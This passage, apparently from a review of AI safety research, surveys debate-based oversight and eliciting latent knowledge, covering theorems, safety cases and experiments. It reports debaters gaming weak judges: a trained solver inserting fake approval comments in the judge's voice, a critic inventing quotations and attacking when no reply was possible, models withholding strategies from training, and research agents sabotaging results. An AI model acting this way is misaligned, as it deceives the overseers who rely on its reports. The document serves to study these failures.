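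Mathematical proofs are often fragile in this sense, because one wrong line can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that software can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They also defend the stability requirement, arguing that human judgements are imprecise, so people should distrust a conclusion that depends on dozens of them all being exactly right.

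### What the theorem covers

The theorem sets a reward level of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and one round, this is the 1/16 in the example. An honest Alice earns at least this much on average, whatever Bob does, if her arguments are ρ-stable and she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. For any strategy Alice chooses, Bob also has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly this level multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. So if training gives Bob time to learn his best reply to each version of Alice, she does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

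The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, so she can't get around it by choosing fragile arguments. An honest Alice with only fragile arguments loses her guarantee, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. Developers can also detect failure without knowing the right answers, because Alice's average reward will stay below the guaranteed level.

Bob needs only modestly more computation than Alice when each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so the hundred-step example is far from practical unless Alice splits the steps into small groups.

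The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him another way. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the first version's main theorem, and a July 2026 revision fixed it by redefining stability to limit changes in each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the others.

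### Sampling instead of searching

Two papers from October 2026 use stability more directly. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors, or he can pick a subclaim for further debate. He doesn't need to know where she is lying. If she says that two thirds of the relevant papers support a claim when fewer than half do, she must be misreporting at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching her by picking one of those papers at random. If she cites 50 papers out of 99, he might have to check all 50, so he objects to the argument's sensitivity instead.

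With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie in at least 1 debate out of 1,024. That rate is low, but the full tree has about 9.5 billion endpoints when there are 99 subclaims at each level, and the debaters can repeat the debate. Li and colleagues prove that no black-box protocol can do substantially better, since finding a flawed subclaim takes at least roughly ρ^d human judgements. They conclude that to handle more fragile arguments efficiently, debate theorists will have to stop treating human judgement as a black box.

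*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with no opponent. A single prover carries out a computation that relies on many human answers. The method applies when changing a small share of those answers, say 10%, can't alter the result. If the prover's result is false, more than 10% of the human answers it claims to have used must be wrong. Checking thirty answers at random would miss all of these errors only about 4% of the time.

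The prover must not be able to adjust its claimed answers to suit the questions, so the developers save its state once it has settled on those answers. They ask about one entry, restore the saved state and ask about another. No answer can depend on the other questions, as long as the prover has no outside memory that survives the reset. Cross-examination relies on the same idea.

Guan and colleagues tested this with the image classifier that served as the judge in the original debate experiment on handwritten digits. Their largest computation called the classifier about 67 million times. Across all the sizes they tested, the checker typically called it about 76 times, with roughly a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, not counting a one-off preparation step.

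In theory, then, a judge can check a sufficiently stable argument without an opponent. An opponent is most useful when the argument is fragile and the opponent knows how to find its flaw, as Bob did when counting primes. Neither method helps when an argument is fragile and nobody can locate the flaw.

### Knowledge that works "just because"

These results all assume that an argument exists whose smallest parts people can judge. Prover-estimator debate also requires the honest prover to know the answer to every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model that can do this as one that in some sense "knows" the main answer. The predictor in the barrister exchange forecasts correctly, so it may know the answer, but it may be unable to answer the subclaims of any argument that would persuade a person.

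Some knowledge of this kind might still qualify. Suppose the predictor has learned that a certain flicker in the picture indicates tampering, though nobody knows why, and the rule was correct in 970 of 1,000 recorded cases that people can check. The claim that the rule is right more than 90% of the time has a ρ of about 14, because it would be overturned only if at least 70 of the 970 successes were mistakes. A judge could test the claim by sampling the records, so Barnes's worry about going through all the data seems too pessimistic for a rule like this.

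But success on cases people can check doesn't show that the rule also works for a theft nobody would recognise. The same limit applies to a tool for reading the predictor's internal state.

Other knowledge could not be broken into steps a judge can check. The predictor might combine a million weak signals, none of which matches anything a person could call true or false. Its conclusion might be so stable that thousands of the signals could be wrong without changing it, but the debate would still never reach a subclaim for a person to judge. If gradient descent often finds such knowledge more easily than it finds explanations, as Christiano and colleagues suspect, this case could be common.

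### Two kinds of hope

Researchers disagree about how much prover-estimator debate changes. One, who saw two broad reasons for hope, objected that it leaves the original examples unsolved, because the difficulty was always to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both when they are unstable. A defender replied that anyone who hadn't realised that only completeness (whether honest arguments can win) was at stake should see the result as real progress.

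Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. They might be hard to construct for most false claims, or most things that debaters know might have a short, stable argument. Perhaps the honest debaters in the early human experiments used poor tactics, and would have done better with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain of reasoning.

Translation is a counterexample. A model that has learned to translate between two languages without seeing any paired texts may know that a translation is right because it fits with everything else the model has read, yet have no short argument to offer a judge who speaks only one of the languages. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

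The other hope is a protocol that shows whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. The judge could then trust a long, fragile proof when its parts match the debaters' own understanding of the subject, and distrust the claim about ranges without factors. This would let debate handle many more honest arguments, but it would still fall short of ELK, because a model may know things for which it has no argument that people can understand.

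Earlier experiments were mostly too limited to show how often obfuscation occurs, so researchers have proposed new tests. In one, the debaters can read a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't. The debaters argue over whether the proof uses some other theorem. The dishonest debater may present a different, valid proof, so checking each line for errors won't expose the lie. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and it isn't clear what independent evidence could settle that.

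## Whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic

Even when people can check each step of an argument, they will sometimes make mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends largely on whether the debaters can predict them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people label 1,000 training questions about the SmartVault and get 20 of them wrong. If they always make the same kind of mistake, such as missing a theft when the lights flicker, a human simulator can learn the pattern and match all 1,000 labels. A direct translator, which answers truthfully, matches only 980. If the labellers instead press the wrong button now and then, the simulator can't predict when, and both reporters match 980.

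| Labellers' mistakes | Direct translator's score | Human simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random, on 2% of questions | 98% | 98% |
| Predictable, on 2% of questions | 98% | 100% |

Training favours the simulator in the bottom row. In the other two rows the scores are equal, so the result depends on which kind of reporter training tends to find. Random mistakes also do surprisingly little harm to learning in general. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one.

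Christiano and colleagues recognise that systematic mistakes favour the simulator, but they leave the issue for later, partly because training could produce a simulator even from perfect labels. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about a similar problem before them, was more concerned about mistakes in the data. They expect that a method which favoured translators when the labels were perfect would still work despite a few mistakes. If the reporter needs only 10,000 examples, for instance, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless.

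They suggest several ways to get the rate that low. Developers could stop asking the reporter to match people's exact answers, and penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better. They could find the few examples that push the reporter hardest towards simulation and relabel them more carefully. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, much as an opponent does in a debate.

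### Mistakes the judge would take back

An opponent can correct a judge's mistake only if the objection changes the judge's mind. Suppose the labellers would take back 15 of their 20 mistakes once somebody mentioned the flickering lights, but would defend the other 5 because they have a firm, false belief about how cameras fail. The translator's score rises from 98% to 99.5%, but the simulator still beats it with 100%. The simulator now has to predict what the labellers believe after hearing the objection, so its answers become correct in those 15 cases but stay wrong in the other 5.

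Christiano and colleagues think an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will think should find it fairly easy to point out human mistakes. People can often end up unsure without harm, provided they stay confident about enough cases to train on. But a sophisticated AI might talk people into doubting anything, including their correct labels. Christiano and colleagues hope that debate or a similar method would protect against this, but that requires a judge who can tell good doubts from bad ones.

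Whether the judge's mistakes are random or predictable also affects the debaters' rewards. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 10% of debates, the truthful debater still has a 90% chance of winning, so arguing for the truth is the better strategy on every question. A judge who is always wrong on one recognisable tenth of the questions and right on the rest is also 90% accurate, but rewards debaters for arguing falsely on that tenth.

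Whether a mistake is random also depends on what the debaters know. Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated. A tired judge's lapses may look random to the developers, but a debater that has learned judges stop checking figures after page four can put its weakest figure on page five. So the same judge's mistakes may become more systematic as debaters improve.

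Developers may also overestimate how well human evaluators do. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies that seemed to show that simple oversight methods work. They found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

*Can we trust the judge?* proposes building known human biases into the debaters' adversarial training and modeling the judge with signal detection theory. This theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell true claims from false ones and how readily they say "true". A judge who accepts too many false claims may be good at telling them from true ones but too willing to say "true", and developers could correct for that by demanding stronger evidence. That correction would not help with a false claim that the judge can't tell from a true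 one.

### A safety case that allows for mistakes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a "safety case" to show how debate could be good enough in practice even if judges make some systematic mistakes. In a safety case, developers lay out step by step why they believe a system won't cause unacceptable harm when people use it for a given purpose, and back each step with evidence. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

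UK AISI argues that such an agent would be safe if four things were true:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. So few mistakes cannot cause unacceptable harm.

"Honesty" in this argument means giving correct answers, so an agent can count as honest without consulting its own beliefs about the world. Supporters can therefore accept some simulation of human judgement, but they then have to show that this judgement is good. The next table lists the most important assumptions here and what would happen to each if the debaters became human simulators.

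| Assumption | What developers would have to show | If the debaters became human simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Good human input | People make few systematic mistakes on the questions they have to judge, and the model that stands in for them copies them accurately | **Fails** on any kind of question where simulators regularly win with false answers |
| Exploration in training | The debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn them much more reward | Holds, because a simulator can earn as much reward as the judge will give |
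| Continued training in deployment | Regular retraining keeps the error rate from rising | **May fail**, because retraining preserves the simulators and new questions may fall where the judge is wrong |
| Low stakes | Serious harm would take more mistakes than the agent is likely to make in one run | **May fail**, because simulators' mistakes come in clusters |

UK AISI expects random mistakes to cancel out during training and worries only about systematic ones. Developers could look for systematic mistakes by holding trial debates on questions with known answers, such as those in mathematics. But people may judge other subjects differently, and may have biases that nobody has noticed. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. It limits the sketch to AI research partly because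 moral and emotional biases should matter less there.

The exploration assumption concerns models that deliberately avoid certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. UK AISI has no reliable way to rule this out. One idea is to stop training Alice, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls. If it hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But this only tests whether the debaters are trying to win, and a simulator could pass because it is trying to win too. UK AISI acknowledges that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad. If the judge has blind spots, more exploration will find more of them.

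### What retraining cannot remove

During deployment, debate continues to judge everything the agent does, and the developers retrain it after every k decisions. Let D be the most harm that a single decision can do, and let ε be the share of mistakes that remain when the debaters play well. UK AISI suggests that the total harm over T decisions would then grow no faster than

D × k × √T + D × ε × T

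The first term comes from mistakes caused by changes in the agent's situation, which retraining gradually corrects. Averaged over all decisions, it is D × k / √T, which shrinks as T grows. The second term averages D × ε however long training continues. With k = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the two are equal after 100 million decisions. After that, most of the bound comes from the second term, the mistakes that retraining can't remove. A judge's systematic mistakes belong in the second term because retraining uses the same judge.

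UK AISI would have a specially trained version of the model debate the finished paper several times, and would use the paper only if the judge found it true every time. If the judge had an independent 1 in 10 chance of missing a flaw in each debate, it would miss the flaw in all of three debates only 1 time in 1,000. But repeating the debate doesn't help if the judge can't recognise that kind of flaw at all.

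Clustering matters for the last assumption. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 1% of all actions are mistakes, and sabotage takes 30 mistakes in one run. If mistakes are independent, a run has about a 1 in 5 million chance of containing that many. But if the judge is always wrong on one kind of task, which makes up 1 run in 100, and never wrong on others, the average is still 1% but the chance of a run containing enough mistakes rises to 1 in 100. Resetting the datacentre stops runs from coordinating, but simulators don't need to coordinate to repeat a mistake that the same judge always rewards. However, a simulator isn't trying to do harm, and UK AISI cautiously treats every mistake as if an enemy had chosen it, so most clusters should do much less damage than the calculation allows for.

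UK AISI describes the whole argument as "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to work out which hazards could cause which harms. By that standard, developers should ask early what harm each kind of judging mistake could do, as well as how many mistakes there are.

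### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving's 2025 post proposes a debate rule to handle mistakes that a judge would defend. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may choose a set of up to ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument would survive human mistakes on any set of questions that size.

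Under this rule, Bob doesn't have to persuade anyone. Suppose Alice claims that the diamond is in the SmartVault, and her evidence is that people who examine the video see nothing wrong with it. Bob knows about the attack through the transistors but can't explain it, so he overrules people's answers about that camera. Alice loses unless she has other evidence, such as the weight on the pedestal or a guard's inspection, that Bob can't also overrule within his limit.

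The owner avoids a false assurance but doesn't learn whether there was a theft, just as when a debater admits ignorance. The rule reveals how widely Alice's evidence is spread, but it doesn't draw out what Bob knows about the transistors.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that developers can't measure ε on questions whose right answers nobody knows, and that the rule may be far too strict. Suppose the debate is about whether a program will ever stop running, and the judge can consult an oracle that answers such questions. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so if Bob may choose which answers to overrule after hearing the debate's topic, he can overrule every relevant one. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

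In reply to the first objection, Irving wrote that larger teams with more expertise and time can give better answers to some questions, which would help to estimate ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what keeps the system useful rather than by what is safe.

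How often people are wrong also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters might take 90% of their questions from that 1%. The human answers in the debate would then be wrong 90% of the time even though the assumption was true. Developers can always see which questions the debaters ask, but they may not know how often each kind of question normally comes up.

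If they did know, a method borrowed from cross-examination could enforce Bob's limit. Just after the debaters hear the question, the developers save a copy of Bob, and Irving calls this copy Cliff. To check that Cliff wouldn't overrule human answers too often, they ask him whether he would do so on a random sample of ordinary questions, resetting him after each one. In the debate itself, Bob may overrule an answer only where Cliff would. This is difficult because Cliff has to decide in advance how to treat a huge number of questions that might never come up.

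### Questions outside familiar ground

A critic of the safety case worried that debaters would lead people, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose, to kinds of questions they have never considered. People may give confused answers to such questions, or may need a longer period of philosophical reflection than training allows. A strange enough argument might even work on a person as a jailbreak works on a language model.

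Supporters replied that developers can keep the questions in deployment similar to those in training and continue retraining. They also hope to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from those people usually get right. They compare human judgement to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but works well within known limits. Even if the debaters knew a better theory that they couldn't explain, people could still follow an argument that a question lies outside the range where the old theory has been tested, and the debate would then return no answer.

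This would limit the harm from systematic mistakes by restricting what people can use. The supporters accept that the AI systems would know the better theory and that people would have to manage without it. In ELK's terms, that knowledge would remain latent. The approach is acceptable only if people can manage without the better theory, which they might not be able to do if a less scrupulous competitor used it.

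The critic doubted that anyone can mark the limits of human judgement in philosophy as clearly as physicists can mark the limits of Newton's theory. People readily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are hard to talk out of them, so they may feel most certain on the questions where they should report uncertainty.

### How high the stakes are

UK AISI hopes companies could use debate-trained agents for safety research on later, more dangerous systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of this research depends on tasks where people make systematic mistakes in judgment, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Training on human approval would then leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. UK AISI had hoped for nearly the opposite, that people's remaining mistakes would tend to be the less serious ones. No measurement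 settles which is right, but the transistor attack shows that a mistake can be both very serious and very hard to notice.

According to the paper, mistakes can also arise when people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals start out even, and ten studies each halve them. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and show nothing, the probability is about 5%. Existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence like this. An opponent could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how likely it is to be false.

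None of these proposals meets the standard that Christiano and colleagues set for ELK, which is a method that works however the predictor reasons. With these proposals, a debater may still win with a false answer when the judge's mistake is predictable and firmly held, but they are designed to keep such mistakes rare or harmless. That is reasonable when no single mistake can do much damage, repeating a mistake doesn't add up to a disaster, and something other than the judge will reveal the mistake in time.

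In some settings, a single mistake by the judge does little harm and comes to light later. If an AI guarding a warehouse of ten thousand cheap parts lets somebody steal a few, the monthly stock count will show the loss, and the developers can then correct both the AI and the judge. Many single experiments in a research programme are similar, because a later experiment can expose a false result.

The decision to release a powerful new model is different, even if it rests on thousands of such experiments. If the overall assessment is wrong, the first sign may be the harm itself. UK AISI expects its low-stakes assumption will probably not hold for the most dangerous systems. For those, it suggests having the agent propose many actions and using debate to choose among them before it acts. But if the judge prefers plans that only look safe, proposing more plans gives the agent more chances to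 find one.

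## What experiments with debaters and judges have found

Experimenters can measure how often a judge is wrong by choosing questions whose answers they already know. The judge must also know less or reason less well than the debaters, since otherwise the judge would have little need for a debate. This gap can take several forms, which would affect the SmartVault's owner in different ways.

| Gap | In the SmartVault | What would close it |
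|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | The owner hasn't seen the page of the log that records the theft | Showing her the page |
| Lesser ability | She has the whole log but can't work out what it implies | More skill, time or computing power |
| Missing concepts | The theft relies on a property of transistors that nobody has described to her | Teaching her the concept, if anyone can |

Early experiments mostly hid information from the judge, while more recent ones mostly use a judge less able than the debaters. The hardest cases in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) involve concepts the judge lacks, so both kinds of experiment provide only indirect evidence about those cases.

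### Hidden passages

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and judges. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. The stories were 5,000–8,000 words long, and debaters could show the judge certified quotations, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one debater argues alone for an assigned answer that has an even chance of being wrong. In the talk, consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.

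The debaters came from New York University's competitive debating team. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* reports that judges' accuracy in the later stages was about 84% with debate, roughly ten points higher than with consultancy, and that the debates used only 68% as many words. But after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6–7% of questions.

In 52% of the judges' mistakes in consultancy, a dishonest consultant had key evidence that the judge failed to get. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The most common problem in debates, involved in 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater used the story poorly. In 25%, the judge ended the debate too early. Rhetoric and style accounted for only 8% of mistakes in either condition.

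This is the favourable case from the SmartVault example, in which a debater can show the judge evidence that she can check. A reader who sees the right passage will usually understand it, so we can learn little from the experiment about cases in which the judge wouldn't understand the evidence even after seeing it.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a passage hidden from the judge. They made some debaters more persuasive by having them write several speeches and keeping the one a GPT-4 judge preferred. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts from both AI and human judges. A critic replied that the paper's summary overstated its findings, because hiding a passage leaves the judge less informed than the debaters but just as clever, and future judges may not be as clever as the debaters. The researchers agreed to qualify the summary.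 They had first tried debates with nothing hidden, but these did not improve on the judge's unaided answers. Even with hidden passages, judges weaker than GPT-4 gained little or nothing from debate.

Other experiments trained the debaters. The 2023 talk describes early runs in which copies of Claude 2 each wrote one essay for an assigned side, and another copy, trained on the right answers, judged them. Training raised the debaters' Elo rating, a measure of strength borrowed from chess, by about 100 points, which means they should win about 64% of debates against the untrained version. The judge's accuracy rose too, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* says this earlier work failed to show a significant increase, and presents its own self-play result as the first to show one. Both projects assigned the debaters their sides, which limits what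 the results show about latent knowledge.

### Weaker judges with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks. In some, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. In others, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

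Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants have to defend wrong answers, and a judge answering alone is a harder test. When there was a hidden passage, judges with debate did better than lone judges who couldn't read the passage, but no better than lone judges who could. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over a lone judge. Kenton and colleagues suspected this was partly because the judges had probably been trained on many questions to answer and few debates to judge.

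They also looked at cases where a model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. A consultant arguing alone convinced the judge equally often whether this answer was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes as much as its knowledge. When the model faced an opponent, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers but was much better at rejecting wrong ones. An opponent can therefore help even when the first debater is sincere but mistaken.

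Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested newer models, again with nothing hidden. A proposer solves a problem. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same developer decides whether the solution is correct. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and a later update added more than 700 olympiad-level maths problems.

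The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right solutions and on wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. Accuracy alone would overstate the skill of a judge who accepts every solution. In the puzzle experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, such a judge would have been right 60.8% of the time but would have had a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
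|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
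| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate improved on consultancy in five of the eight rows. In one of these, the maths test with gpt-oss, debate only matched a judge who read just the solution. The consultant's defence had made the judge perform worse, and adding the critic reversed this. Debate did noticeably better than the solution-only judge in four rows.

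A reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because debate makes judges' verdicts more balanced. The researchers replied with ordinary accuracy figures. Debate raised accuracy over consultancy by about 11 points on the puzzles and 8 on programming with the larger Qwen models. On maths, the gains were 2.5 and 5 points with the larger Qwen and gpt-oss models respectively.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, in the three pairings that gained in the original experiments, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7–10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for the SmartVault's owner, who has more to lose from a false assurance than from a false alarm.

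### What the judge does with a critique

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree (a branching diagram with a single root) with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. A judge who saw only the proposer's side tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through the case, confirmed the error and rejected the program. The judge didn't need to be an expert programmer because the critic had reduced the problem to a small sum.

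In another problem, a program failed when n was 0, and the critic correctly identified the failure. The gpt-oss-20B judge drew up a table of checks, but its row for n = 0 relied on a special rule that the program didn't contain, and the judge confidently overruled the critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge treated the critique as testimony to reconcile with the proposer's and didn't check it against the program. Checkable evidence therefore helps only if the judge checks it competently.

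The researchers measured how often judges who reached correct verdicts had done some checking of their own. In the three pairings that gained, the figure was between 91% and 100% in full debates. For the gpt-oss-20B judge, it was 82% after hearing a consultant but only 31% after a debate. This judge seems to have checked less because a critic was present.

But judges who check may still depend heavily on the critic. For the programming pair that gained, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic. The high checking rates don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts.

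This affects how far the study's results apply to debate as a training method, because a judge that mainly trusts its critic will do well with a candid critic but badly with one that has learned to win. The critics in the study hadn't been trained to win, and they could agree with the proposer, so they had no particular reason to misreport what they thought. One reader called the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

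The study also found no benefit from rebuttals at this stage, since a single critique did about as well as a full debate. The number of rounds had also made little difference in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments. In theory, debate relies on later rounds to narrow a large disagreement to a small one, but in these tasks a capable critic could often name the decisive test immediately. Few experiments have tested whether debaters can narrow disagreements that need many rounds.

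### Training against a judge

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves competition maths problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and was never updated. It voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers needed word limits to stop critics from overwhelming the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

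Without a critic, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge's approval rose. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the decline probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. However, Alice took longer to reach her best with a critic, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable and used only half of each batch to train her to solve problems.

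The transcripts show that Bob, the critic, changed what Alice learned. When she faced the judge alone, she began inserting comments in the judge's voice or Bob's, as if somebody had already approved her work. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

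Bob's usual instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because his reward came from votes against Alice. He behaved the same way when given openly adversarial instructions. He found real gaps in her reasoning, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problems.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solutions, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although she also used capital letters and accusations. So an extra round can help in training when the judge is weak, even though rebuttals added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests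 of untrained debaters.

Another team trained debaters in 2026 on easier maths problems, with Qwen3-30B debating and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judging. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the share of the proposer's solutions that were correct kept rising, presumably because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. These were single runs, but they show that a model's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. This matters because developers may use the trained model's answers without running a debate.

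### Does the opponent have to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a way to imitate debate training without changing any model's weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers then applied "best-of-n" selection, which draws n solutions at random and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If the N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of selecting the solution with rank r is

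(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, increasing n from 1 to 10 raises the top-ranked solution's chance of being selected from 2% to about 18%. A larger n therefore acts like stronger training pressure. The researchers could increase it for the proposer and the critic separately.

On programming problems, selecting solutions to please a judge who saw no critique made them less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect. Selecting the critiques most damaging to the proposer made no further measurable difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. This seems to suggest that having an opponent matters more than training it.

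By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs for their 2026 experiments that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and they concluded that Bob, the critic, had to train alongside Alice. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Best-of-n selection treats each problem separately, whereas a model in training can find a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to expose it. Arcadia Alignment also tested only 28 problems in its main experiment and warns that its method could miss small benefits from a stronger critic. The main evidence for training the critic is still Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs.

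All these experiments use a simple format of solution and critique, without the safeguards in the theorems on honest play. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

### What debaters know and what they argue

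Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback, with no opposing debater, can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Eliciting latent knowledge also depends on whether the model represents the truth while it gives such an answer. That is harder to establish, because the model could instead have become worse at the task.

When models in Carro and colleagues' study were free to choose a side, they tended to choose the one that matched the judge's known views, but they argued more persuasively for positions they already held. Sincere arguments may therefore have an advantage in debate, even if models don't always choose to make them. But the study treated a model's direct answers as its beliefs, and those answers can themselves be predictions of what the questioner wants to hear.

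The most direct evidence on this comes from a side experiment in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper. They fixed a set of solutions and trained Bob on them with the right answers available, in two separate ways:

1. Bob received a reward for correctly labelling each solution right or wrong himself.
2. Bob received a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what he wrote.

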